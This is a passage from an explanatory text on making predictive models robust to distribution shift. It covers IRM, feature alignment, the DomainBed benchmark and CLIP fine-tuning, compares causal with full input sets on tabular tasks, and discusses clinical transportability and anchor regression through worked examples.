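Some changes can't be represented in a selection diagram. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) points out that the standard framework assumes both populations have the same variables and the same causal graph. A hospital that gives aspirin for chest pain, in case it is a heart attack, breaks this assumption. Its graph has an arrow from C to A, but a selection node can only change how A depends on the causes already in the diagram.

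## Learning invariant features with neural networks

The methods described so far choose among inputs that each have a meaning, such as smoke exposure or aspirin use. An image model's inputs are pixels, and no pixel is stable or unstable by itself. In the chest X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied, a pixel near the corner might show a metal token in one image and a shoulder in the next. Text has the same problem, because the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. A causal graph of the inputs doesn't help either. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) point out that pixels don't cause one another, since the causal relations hold between the things the image shows.

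The network therefore has to compute the stable quantity from the pixels. It helps to divide the network into two parts: a featuriser φ, which turns the image X into a list of numbers called features, and a classifier w, which predicts Y from the features. The developer trains both on labelled data from several environments and adds a penalty that favours "invariant" features. Researchers use that word for two different aims:

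- Feature alignment makes P(φ(X)), the distribution of the features, the same in every environment.
- Invariant prediction makes P(Y | φ(X)) the same in every environment, so that the features are an invariant set.

### Matching the distribution of the features

DANN, an adversarial alignment method from 2016, trains a second network to predict the environment from the features, and trains the featuriser to make those predictions fail. CORAL, from the same year, penalises differences between environments in the means and covariances of the features. Neither penalty uses the label Y, so a developer can also apply them to unlabelled data from a new environment.

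The idea is attractive for a case like the pneumonia study because the model can't be using the hospital's token if no network can predict an image's hospital from the features. But hospitals also differ in the share of their patients who are ill, and a good model's predictions should reflect that.

Suppose an X-ray shows perfectly whether a patient has pneumonia. At the old hospital 50 of 100 patients have it, and at the new one 90 of 100. A model trained on the old hospital alone can be right about everyone at both. Now align the features. The predictions depend only on the features, so the model must flag the same share of patients at both hospitals. If it is still right about everyone at the old hospital, it flags 50 patients at the new one and misses at least 40 of the 90 who are ill. Its accuracy there is at most 60%. (Arjovsky and colleagues use the same two frequencies and give the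 limit as 20%, which is an arithmetic slip.)

The same reasoning works for any disease frequencies. If a model flags the same share q of patients at two hospitals, its error rate at each hospital is at least the difference between q and the share of patients there who are ill. The two error rates add up to at least the difference in disease frequency, whatever q is. Between Mount Sinai and NIH, that difference is 33 percentage points.

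*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves a lower bound of this kind for any method that aligns features. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) adds that when label frequencies differ, better alignment means a worse combined error. One way to avoid this, from *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019), is to let features be more common in the new environment by up to a chosen factor. In the example, a factor of 1.8 would permit the perfect model, but the developer must choose it without knowing how many of the new patients are ill.

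Alignment can also penalize a stable feature. In the smoking example, X is the safe input, but its distribution is different at a hospital with more smokers. Alignment may also keep unstable features. According to *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026), DANN and similar methods often align backgrounds or colours instead of the features causally related to the class.

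### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues pursue the other aim. They look for features on which one classifier is the best possible in every training environment at once. If Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is the following problem:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘φ) over φ and w,

subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier on top of φ has a lower loss than w.

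With squared error, the best classifier predicts the mean of Y given the features, so the constraint requires this mean to be the same function of the features in every environment. This is slightly weaker than requiring the whole conditional distribution of Y to be invariant, because the spread of Y around the mean may differ. If the noise e in the smoking example were larger at one hospital, the residual test of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues would reject X, but IRM could keep it.

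The constraint is hard to enforce because checking it means solving another optimisation problem in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues first consider fitting the best classifier in each environment and penalising its distance from w. But if φ contains Z multiplied by a tiny number, the best classifier multiplies it back up, so the penalty doesn't shrink as φ relies less on Z. The penalty drops suddenly only when Z is completely removed, and training that changes φ gradually can't reach that point.

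Their practical version treats φ as the whole predictor and multiplies its output by a dummy number w, fixed at 1:

minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w·φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ].

If scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would reduce the loss in some environment, the slope of the loss with respect to that scaling isn't zero there, and the training objective adds a penalty. The constant λ sets the weight of invariance relative to accuracy.

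In the smoking example, g is again 1 at one hospital and 0 at the other. For squared error, the slope is −2 times the average of prediction × (Y − prediction).

| Predictor | Slope at g = 1 | Slope at g = 0 | Sum of the two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling, (6X + 2Z)/7 | 0.08 | −0.08 | 1.71 |
| X | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| (X + Z)/2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Pooling incurs a penalty because its predictions are slightly too large at one hospital and slightly too small at the other. Neither X nor (X + Z)/2 incurs a penalty, although (X + Z)/2 fails badly when g is negative. The two also have the same total error, so the IRM objective has the same value for both. The residual test would distinguish them, because the errors of (X + Z)/2 are 0.5 at one hospital and 1.5 at the other. Adding a third hospital would also distinguish them unless its g were 0 or 1, because the slope for (X + Z)/2 is g(g − 1).

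### The coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, after adding a misleading colour:

1. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as class 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as class 1.
2. They flipped each label with probability 25%, so that nobody can predict it from the digit's shape with more than 75% accuracy.
3. They coloured each image red or green. The colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

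During training, then, colour is a better guide to the label than shape.

| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Pooling on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

IRM removed most of the dependence on colour without anyone specifying colour as the problem. However, the signal was unusually clear because there was only one unstable feature, and its strength differed in each training environment.

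C-DANN, a variant of DANN, aligns the features separately within each class, which avoids the trouble with label frequencies. Arjovsky and colleagues note that this kind of method could in principle do equally well here, but only because the digits are equally common in every environment. Suppose instead that half the digits are 5 or higher in one environment and 80% are in another. Then 75% of the images labelled 1 show a high digit in the first environment, and 92% do in the second. Class-conditional alignment would therefore reject the digit's shape as a feature, even though a high digit has a 75% chance of the label 1 in both environments.

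IRM's advantage also depends on the amount of training data. In another version of the task, *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports test accuracies of 72% for IRM and 69% for pooling with 500 training images. With 2,000 images, the accuracies were 91% and 90%.

### How many environments IRM needs

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that linear IRM finds a predictor that is invariant across all environments if there are enough sufficiently different training environments. The number required grows with the number of input variables, so images would require far too many. However, they observe that two environments are often enough in practice.

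*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows exactly how many training environments invariant risk minimization (IRM) needs in a simple model of classification. The label Y is 1 or −1. Some hidden features are related to Y in the same way in every environment, while others, the environmental features, have an average of Y × μₑ, where μₑ depends on the environment. The network's input is a mixture of all these features. With a linear mixture and unlimited data from each environment, IRM recovers the best invariant predictor if and only if there are more training environments than environmental features.

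An example with two environmental features shows what goes wrong below the threshold. Suppose the features average 3 and 1 for ill patients at one hospital, and 1 and 3 at another. For healthy patients the signs are reversed, and both features have variance 1 throughout. Each feature alone is unstable, but their sum averages 4 for ill patients at both hospitals, so the same classifier on the sum is best at both. The sum satisfies the IRM constraint and carries extra information about Y, so a predictor that includes it has a lower loss than the correct one. At a new hospital where the averages for ill patients are −3 and −1, the sum indicates the wrong diagnosis. A third training hospital with averages of 1 and 1 would have revealed that the sum is not invariant.

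Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that such a combination exists whenever there are too few environments and their averages are linearly independent. Under further conditions, a predictor that uses only environmental features outperforms the invariant one in training. The exact threshold for the number of environments is specific to this model. The smoking example, a regression with a single unstable input, still needs three hospitals.

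When φ is nonlinear, more environments may not help. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor as follows:

1. Draw a ball around the average environmental features of each training environment, large enough to contain nearly all its cases.
2. Inside the balls, use only the invariant features.
3. Outside them, use everything, as pooling would.

Hardly any training cases fall outside the balls, so the predictor's IRM penalty is tiny, and it shrinks exponentially as the number of environmental features grows. But if a new environment is far enough from all the old ones, nearly all its cases fall outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like pooling in the very situation where invariance was supposed to help. If the environmental features are reversed strongly enough, the predictor is wrong more than 97% of the time. Training environments that covered all the possibilities would prevent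 this, but then pooling would do about as well.

This proves that the objective can't rule out such a predictor, but not that training would find one, and training the network on coloured digits evidently did not. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) finds that even in simple cases, the practical penalty can miss natural invariances and do worse in new environments than pooling the data.

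Others have proposed replacing the IRM penalty with a penalty for differences in loss between environments. This would rule out (X + Z)/2 in the smoking example, but it would also penalize X if the noise differed between hospitals. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their negative results to these alternatives.

### DomainBed

By 2020 there were dozens of methods for domain generalisation, and most papers reported an improvement over pooling. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on IRM, suspected that inconsistent experiments explained much of the reported improvement. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), they introduced DomainBed, a common test for nine methods on seven image collections, including the coloured digits, photographs and sketches of the same kinds of object, and wildlife camera pictures.

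The study left out each environment in turn, trained networks on the others and measured their accuracy on the one left out. For every method and left-out environment, it tried 20 random settings of the quantities a developer has to choose, such as λ. It repeated the whole procedure three times, which required training 45,900 networks.

Choosing among the 20 settings is difficult because a developer has no labelled data from the new environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways to choose: by accuracy on held-out images from the training environments, by accuracy on each training environment when it was left out of training, and by accuracy on images from the test environment. A developer can't use the third in practice, but it shows how well a method could do with ideal settings. The table gives the results for the first and third.

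| Method | All seven collections, settings chosen on training environments | All seven, chosen on test environment | Coloured digits, chosen on training environments | Coloured digits, chosen on test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 67.0% | 68.9% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 69.2% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 69.1% | 51.7% | 57.6% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 68.2% | 51.5% | 58.3% |
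| C-DANN | 66.1% | 68.7% | 51.9% | 62.0% |

No method beat pooling by more than one percentage point on average, however they chose the settings. Their version of pooling also beat the best published results on the four collections where they made the comparison. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it reached 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the previous best. They attribute these improvements to a larger network, random alterations of the training images and careful tuning.

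The coloured digits explain much of the result for IRM. It beat pooling by almost 12 points when the settings came from the test environment, and by nothing when they came from the training environments. Using colour raises accuracy in the training environments, so a developer who judges by that accuracy will tend to choose a λ too small to remove it. (An average of 52% looks like guessing, but it conceals a sharp contrast. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that the standard methods it tried stay accurate when the hidden environment has 80% or 90% agreement between colour and label, and fail only when the agreement is reversed.)

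Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz think that in the other six collections, the environment changes how the images look but probably not which label belongs to an image. This is covariate shift, so training on pooled data leaves little to correct. A penalty may still do harm in such cases. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) argues that it can raise the training error and so reduce accuracy in both old and new environments.

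### Large pretrained models

Most recent work starts from a model already trained on a very large collection of images, usually CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, trained on at least 400 million captioned images to give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers. It can classify an image without further training by finding the description, such as "a photo of a dog", whose list is most similar to the image's.

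*Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) repeated the DomainBed test on five collections with an open version of CLIP. It also divided the test images by how well the model had matched each image to its correct label before fine-tuning.

| Method | All images | Well-matched images | Poorly matched images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 71.5% | 79.0% | 48.1% |
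| Pooling | 65.5% | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL | 65.0% | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| CLIPood | 78.1% | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 77.7% | 84.1% | 57.2% |
| Training that includes the test environment | 86.8% | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Fine-tuning by pooling made the model worse, and aligning the features with CORAL didn't help. The successful methods preserve what the network learned in pretraining. CLIPood averages the fine-tuned weights with the original ones, and MIRO keeps the network's internal features close to CLIP's. Specialised methods can now beat pooling by 12 points, but they don't do so by looking for invariance across the training environments. The margin may be somewhat inflated, because Teterwak and colleagues used each method's recommended settings and did not repeat DomainBed's search.

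These methods also depend on what the original model had learned. On images that closely match what it had learned, CLIPood scores within 7 points of a model whose training included the test environment, but on poorly matched images it falls 19 points short. On wildlife camera pictures from an unseen location, CLIPood reached 58.5%, compared with 92.4% for a model that had also trained on pictures from there.

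DomainBed's "new" environments may not be new to a pretrained model. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) objected that the benchmark's rules don't cover pretrained weights, which may leak information about the test data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tested this by training CLIP on 57 million natural images, with drawings and other renditions filtered out. This model did much worse on renditions, so CLIP's success with them came largely from having seen many before. That is fine for a developer who only wants a model that works on drawings, but it doesn't show that CLIP will work on kinds of image that are rare on the internet.

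Methods from 2026 mostly continue in this direction. *SHED* (2026) fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder, keeps its text encoder fixed, and is designed to remove style differences before matching images to class names. *Bridging Domains through Subspace-Aware Model Merging* (2026) fine-tunes a separate copy of CLIP for each environment and merges the copies, in tests that include two medical datasets. *Zero-Shot Domain Generalization via Domain Prompt Learning* (2026) uses no images from the old environments. It leaves CLIP unchanged and adds learned components to the text descriptions to represent visual styles. It had the best results on three of four standard datasets, while other methods did better on the fourth in some settings.

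Other new objectives still address unstable correlations directly. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* trains against a range of plausible new environments, using a small amount of unlabelled data from the actual new environment. It reports gains over pooling of 38.9% on Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird, but only 6.6% on coloured digits. Jalaldoust and colleagues have the developer state in a selection diagram that the mechanism behind the colour may change, and train for the worst case the diagram allows. The developer doesn't have to discover the unstable feature from a few environments, but must know it in advance.

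### Do the benchmarks contain the right kind of shift?

On many popular benchmarks, the models that are most accurate in the old environments are also the most accurate in the new one. Some researchers take this pattern, called "accuracy on the line", as evidence that harmful unstable correlations are rare. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue instead, in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, that the benchmarks lack the shifts they are supposed to test, so they can't show whether a method protects against them. According to related work, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a benchmark is a suitable test only if the unstable correlation is reversed or much weaker in the new environment.

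In the smoking example, a benchmark that trained models at g = 1 and tested them at g = 0.5 would rank (X + Z)/2 above X. That ranking is correct for the test hospital, but it would reverse at g = 0. So DomainBed's result is good evidence that pooling handles changes in visual style, but weak evidence about shortcuts like the hospital tokens.

How much this counts against the benchmarks depends on which shifts models meet in use. If correlations usually weaken a little and rarely reverse, the existing tests favour the right models. But an average can hide reversals. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched the test images of widely used benchmarks and found groups on which accuracy in the old environments no longer predicts accuracy in the new one. The images in these groups had recognisable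 content in common, which matters because a search through enough images will always turn up some on which the better models happen to do badly.

Larger models still have this problem. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected questions about images in which an unstable correlation suggests the wrong answer, and the best vision-language model it tested got 37.9% right. Because the questions target this weakness, the figure doesn't show how often it matters in ordinary use. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) found a similar shortcut in reward models, which score other models' answers during training. Those meant to judge answers about images had learned to rely on the text alone. Correcting for this raised their average accuracy on six kinds of shifted data from 68.1% to 78.5%.

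*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* partly reconciles these results. Methods that use environment or group information should help when the unstable signal is simple and changes a lot between environments, as in the coloured digits and Waterbirds. The conditions for removing the signal may not hold when it is spread over many features and changes only subtly, as in most of DomainBed.

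## Whether invariant predictors do better on real data

Tables are better than images for testing whether invariant predictors transfer well, because each column has a name and a meaning. A researcher can look up which columns cause the target, train one model on those and another on all the columns, and compare the two in a new environment. Nastl and Hardt did this for 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024).

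### Causal inputs against all inputs

Each task has training environments and a new environment used only for testing. For example, Nastl and Hardt tested income models in New England after training them on other parts of the United States. They also trained diabetes models on white survey respondents and tested them on respondents of other races.

They sorted the inputs with the help of published research and a medical practitioner:

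- An input is causal if it almost certainly affects the target and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue.
- An input is arguably causal if it is causal, if the influence may run both ways, or if an effect on the target is plausible but uncertain.
- An input is anti-causal if the target almost certainly affects it and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue.

In the diabetes task, the causal inputs are sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity, diet and exercise are only arguably causal, because people often change their habits after a diagnosis. High blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal.

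For each set of inputs, Nastl and Hardt trained many kinds of standard model, from ensembles of decision trees to neural networks. They tried 50 settings of each and chose among them by accuracy on held-out data from the old environments. They then measured accuracy in the old and new environments and the difference between the two, which they call the shift gap.

In all 16 tasks, the models with all inputs had the highest accuracy in both the old and the new environments, within the margin of error. In seven tasks, they also had a significantly smaller shift gap than the models with only causal inputs. The causal models had the smaller gap only when predicting deaths in hospital, where they predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

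The causal models did much the same in seven of the 16 tasks, so part of the result shows only that a few weak inputs can't predict much. For hospital deaths, the strict selection kept five of 7,491 inputs. The arguably causal inputs, which number 1,445 in that task, are a fairer test. They did at least as well as the causal inputs in every task but never beat all inputs, and in 15 tasks their shift gap was indistinguishable from that of all inputs.

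Five tasks had anti-causal inputs, which are effects of the target. Adding them to the causal inputs raised accuracy in the new environment in all five. This is surprising because models that used only the anti-causal inputs did no better than a constant prediction in the old environments, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new one.

IRM and four related methods look for invariance automatically. None of them improved on a standard model with the arguably causal inputs in the eight tasks that had enough training environments to test them. Invariant causal prediction, which also looks for invariance, returned no inputs in five of six tasks. PC, another algorithm for finding causes, listed weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though the influence surely runs the other way.

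The one odd result came from a task of predicting whether pupils answer a question correctly, with ten schools held out for testing. Models were more accurate at the new schools when they left out the skill that the question tests, such as rounding. The skill is clearly a cause of the outcome, so this result doesn't support causal selection. Nastl and Hardt don't explain it. One possible reason is that schools differ in which skills they teach well, so the same skill is easy for pupils at one school and hard for pupils at another.

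### Were the shifts too mild?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, defend the causal theory against this result. One of their arguments is that causal inputs only win after a large shift. They generate data from the equation

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal input, r is a list of other inputs and s sets how strongly those are related to y. They train with s = 1. When s is still 1 in the test data, the model with all inputs does better, but when s is −1, the model with x alone does better.

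We can work out where the advantage changes hands. Suppose that x and r are independent, the noise has variance 1 and b·r has variance v. The full model still assumes s = 1, so its mean squared error is 1 + (1 − s)²v. The model with x alone misses the whole contribution of r, so its error is 1 + s²v. It does better only if s is below one half. The other inputs therefore have to lose more than half of their relation to the target before it pays to leave them out. (Read literally, the equation makes r a cause of y as well, so the example is really about unstable inputs, whether or not they are causes.)

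Nastl and Hardt agree that the shift has to be strong, and found the same in their own simulations. The shifts in their 16 tables don't all seem weak, since some of the drops in accuracy they list are large. The drops range from 1.4 percentage points for high blood pressure to 21.6 for a model of household poverty that they tested on non-citizens, though accuracy rose by 4 points in one task. These figures are rough, since they list a drop of 17.7 points for unemployment but their plotted results show a drop of under 2 points.

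But a large drop may occur just because the new environment contains more people whose outcome is hard to predict, so it doesn't show that an unstable relation misled the model. Machlanski and colleagues looked at the three tasks where causal inputs had lost by the most, and found that many of the non-causal inputs had the same or nearly the same relation to the target in both environments. This explains the result well, but it also means that non-causal inputs were mostly safe to use in these tables.

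### Was the causal classification wrong?

In the same three tasks, Machlanski and colleagues found that many of the inputs labelled causal had the largest concept shifts. For example, place of birth and race were among the least stable predictors of income, and age and two kinds of disability were among the least stable predictors of public health insurance. They take this as a sign that the labels are wrong or that the tables leave out a common cause of the input and the target.

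Another explanation is that the labels are right but the mechanism is not invariant, because a real cause can have different effects in different places. Race affects income partly through discrimination, and employers may not discriminate equally in every region. Nastl and Hardt point out that social scientists expect such variation. For instance, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee, but much less in California.

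Nastl and Hardt also checked how much their conclusions depend on how they labelled the inputs. They removed causal inputs one at a time, added single inputs to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random sets of inputs for each task. Except in the pupils' task, none of these sets significantly beat the full set. This result is more convincing for tasks with few inputs. The task of predicting lead in children's blood has seven, which form only 127 non-empty sets, so 500 draws should cover most of them. The health insurance task has 19 inputs and more than half a million sets, so 500 draws could easily have missed a good one.

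A more basic problem is how the tasks divide people into environments. The models of high blood pressure were trained on people of normal or low weight and tested on overweight people. Excess weight itself raises blood pressure, and none of the 18 inputs records it. In the causal graph, this is an arrow from E to Y that no input can block, so there was probably no invariant set to find. The unemployment task has the same flaw, because it separates people by education but leaves education out of the inputs. But other tasks separate people by region, which is closer to moving a model to a new place, and the full set did better there too.

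Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, attribute the whole pattern to hidden common causes. In one of their simulations, Y rises with X in every environment, but a hidden variable that affects both has a different average in each. A regression on X alone then wrongly gives a negative slope, and so does IRM. Predictions improve when the model also uses an input affected by the hidden variable, even though this input is neither a cause nor an effect of Y.

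This explains how non-causal inputs can make a predictor more stable. In the earlier example of a disease that smoking and asbestos both cause, a patient's address near a shipyard is a clue to unrecorded asbestos exposure, even though the address doesn't cause the disease. The risk given smoking and address therefore differs less between hospitals than the risk given smoking alone.

Reddy and colleagues repeated part of the comparison on eight of the tables, using Nastl and Hardt's labels. XGBoost uses boosting, which builds decision trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of the ones before. Group DRO minimises the loss of the training group with the highest loss, and REx penalises differences in loss between environments.

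| Method | Accuracy in new environments with causal inputs | With arguably causal inputs | With all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

The strict causal set again did worst with every method. But the arguably causal set beat the full set with three of the five methods, by 0.5 to 1.2 points, so the original finding is weaker here. These are averages over five random settings without tuning, and differences this small might disappear with tuning. The choice of method mattered more than the choice of set. In a follow-up, *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*, Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues (2026) also describe boosting as handling such shifts in tabular data better than methods designed for new environments.

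It is unclear how large each kind of shift is in real tables. Reddy and colleagues report covariate shift, label shift and concept shift in all eight tables. In seven of them, they put the concept shift at around 2, on a scale that measures how much information the environment adds about the target once the inputs are known. But a yes-or-no target holds at most one bit of information, so those sizes can't be right. They also cite WhyShift, an earlier empirical study of shifts in tables, for the suggestion that developers collect further inputs that make P(Y | inputs) more stable.

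### Average accuracy and the worst case

Defenders can also reply that the theory guarantees the lowest worst-case error over all environments with the same P(Y | S), not better accuracy in a typical new environment. Results from a single test environment per task can't refute that guarantee.

This is correct, but it is hard to reconcile with the reply about hidden causes. If the tables leave out important causes, P(Y | S) isn't invariant, and the guarantee for the causal models doesn't apply. A developer who gives up accuracy in all 16 environments also needs some reason to expect an environment worse than any of them.

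There is some evidence that invariance can help in the worst case on real data. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* reports that its method was only competitive with others in average accuracy across environments, but had the highest accuracy when each method was judged on its worst environment. The theory predicts this pattern. The paper also calls for more real datasets with bad worst cases, which suggests that such datasets are hard to find.

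### How hospitals measure and record

Models trained on medical records can fail at new hospitals, and choosing inputs by their causal role doesn't solve this problem. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, trace it to 1961, when Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, which then failed on data from elsewhere. Developers today often find that adding a new hospital's data to the training set restores accuracy there, but accuracy at a third hospital can still be close to random.

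Some of these failures are mistakes that a careful developer can avoid. A training set may contain information from after the diagnosis, such as the start of treatment. Two hospitals may use different codes for the same laboratory test. A commercial model for predicting sepsis did worse in an outside evaluation at least partly because the evaluators defined sepsis more carefully.

Other causes lie in how clinical data are produced. A model receives only what the staff recorded about a disease and its causes, which depends on the instruments, which tests they ordered and when they ordered them. Doctors tend to order a test because they suspect an abnormal result, so the recorded values differ from those that untested patients would have had. Lasko and colleagues therefore find it hard to see how any recorded input could be stable across hospitals. Zech and colleagues found that even the pixels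 of an X-ray can reveal which hospital it came from.

Suppose that in the smoking example g stays at 1, but the new hospital records smoking with a hasty questionnaire, which adds an error of variance 1 to X. Smoking still causes cancer exactly as before. The causal model, which uses X alone, now has a mean squared error of 2, no better than predicting the average for everyone. The error of (X + Z)/2 rises only from 0.5 to 0.75, because it gives X half the weight that the causal model does. If the quality of the records changes more than the effects of the disease do, discarding Z makes the model less robust.

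Some clinical researchers recommend choosing inputs by their causal role. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) describes two versions of this advice: keep only the causes of the outcome, or keep its whole Markov blanket. The review argues that a model with fewer inputs is less likely to include something that varies between settings. Leaving out an input may remove that risk for the input itself, but it doesn't make the remaining inputs stable.

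Lasko and colleagues argue that if nearly everything is unstable, removing the unstable parts could ruin the model. They would rather split it into two models. A process model, trained separately for each site, estimates the patient's true condition from the local records. A disease model, shared by all sites, predicts the outcome from that condition.

Lasko and colleagues' best example is a system that reads three-dimensional retinal scans and decides whether to refer the patient to a specialist. Its error rate was 5.5% on scans from the original type of machine and 46% on scans from another type. Its developers retrained only the part that maps the layers of tissue, and the error rate on the new machine fell to 3%. This worked because people could see and label the tissue layers. Nobody can label the true condition behind most hospital records, and Lasko and colleagues knew of no full implementation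 of the approach for such records. They also argue against leaving out unstable inputs, but they don't measure how much accuracy a model would lose without them.

The simpler alternative is to retrain or adjust the whole model with local data, which Lasko and colleagues consider practical and effective. Local data also appear to be more useful than outside data. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) cites a scaling law under which developers would need four times as much outside data to match the gain from doubling the local data.

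### Anchor regression

Anchor regression, which Dominik Rothenhäusler and colleagues published in 2021, lets a developer choose a point between pooling and full invariance. It requires an anchor, a recorded variable that shifts the others, such as the hospital.

When the anchor is the hospital, each prediction error has two parts: the average error at that hospital, and the difference between this patient's error and that average. Anchor regression chooses the coefficients of a linear model to minimise

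(mean squared difference from the hospital's average error) + γ × (mean squared average error of the hospitals).

At γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary mean squared error, so the method is equivalent to pooling. A larger γ penalises a model more heavily for predicting too high at one hospital and too low at another. As γ grows without limit, the method approaches instrumental variables regression, a technique from economics that relies only on the variation the anchor causes.

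The parameter γ also sets how large a shift anchor regression protects against. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) describes a setting where the anchor shifts the inputs by adding to them. In this setting, anchor regression has the lowest worst-case error of any linear model over all new shifts whose mean square is at most γ times that of the shifts in the training data.

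For example, suppose g is always 1 in the smoking example, but the hospitals take patients' starting weights from different records. The recorded weight loss is then Z = Y + n + a, where a is 1 at one training hospital and −1 at the other. Anchor regression gives the predictor (1 − c)X + cZ, with c = 1/(2 + γ). Its mean squared error at a hospital with offset a is (1 − c)² + c²(1 + a²).

| γ | Weight on Z | Error at a = 0 | a = 1 | a = 2 | a = 3 | a = 5 |
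|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pooling) | 1/3 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.56 | 3.33 |
| 4 | 1/6 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1.42 |
| 9 | 1/11 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 1.04 |
| No limit (X alone) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

γ = 4 is the best choice for a developer who expects offsets of up to twice those seen in training, because it has the lowest error in the column for a = 2. Full invariance is best only in the column where the offset is five times larger than in training.

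The protection covers only the kinds of shift that the training data contain. If both hospitals had the same offset, their average errors would not differ and raising γ would change nothing. The method also does not detect a change in g, at least with the hospital as the anchor. Every variable in the original smoking example has mean zero, so the average error is zero at both hospitals whatever g is, and anchor regression gives the same result as pooling for every γ. If the new environment shifts the inputs in a direction that never varied in training, the training data do not determine the worst-case error.

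In the bicycle rental tests of Subbaswamy and colleagues, anchor regression never had a higher error than ordinary regression, but its average error was only about 1% lower. Later work extends the method. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* adds a nonlinear version and applies both versions to predicting adverse events across nine intensive care databases, and *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (2026) addresses rare shifts.

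### When invariance has paid off

Invariant predictors have done best where something broke a relation outright, as with the deleted yeast genes, the reversed digit colours and the tampering in the light tunnel. Where environments differed in more ordinary ways, as with the schools or the DomainBed photographs, pooling the data did about as well or better, and the 16 tables fit that pattern.

The remaining inputs must also predict the target well without the others, and every environment must measure them in the same way. Gene activity in one laboratory comes much closer to this than hospital records do. The environment must affect the target only through the inputs, which rules out several of the tables. The relation that will later change must also differ between the training environments, unless somebody knows in advance that it will change.

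Causal reasoning can also help when the question is causal. For example, researchers trained a model on pneumonia patients to find those with a low risk of dying, who might be safe to treat at home. Patients with asthma appeared to be at low risk because hospitals tended to send them straight to intensive care. Nastl and Hardt say causal methods may prove useful for this task. Lasko and colleagues object that it has little to do with dataset shift, since the model correctly predicted survival under usual hospital care and its users wanted to know about survival without it. Either way, adding inputs would not have fixed the model, and someone had to ask what would happen to the patients under a different treatment.

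A developer with data from several hospitals can repeat Nastl and Hardt's comparison by holding out each hospital in turn. If the model with all inputs does better at every held-out hospital, the argument for using fewer inputs has to be based on a specific change that none of those hospitals has been through, such as a new screening programme or a new prescribing rule.

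## Checking incoming data against properties of the training data

Once a model is in use, a program can compare each new patient's inputs with the training data and raise an alarm when they differ, without waiting months for the outcomes. This check is useful because even testing a model at every available hospital doesn't protect it from a change that none of them has experienced.

### Schemas and ranges

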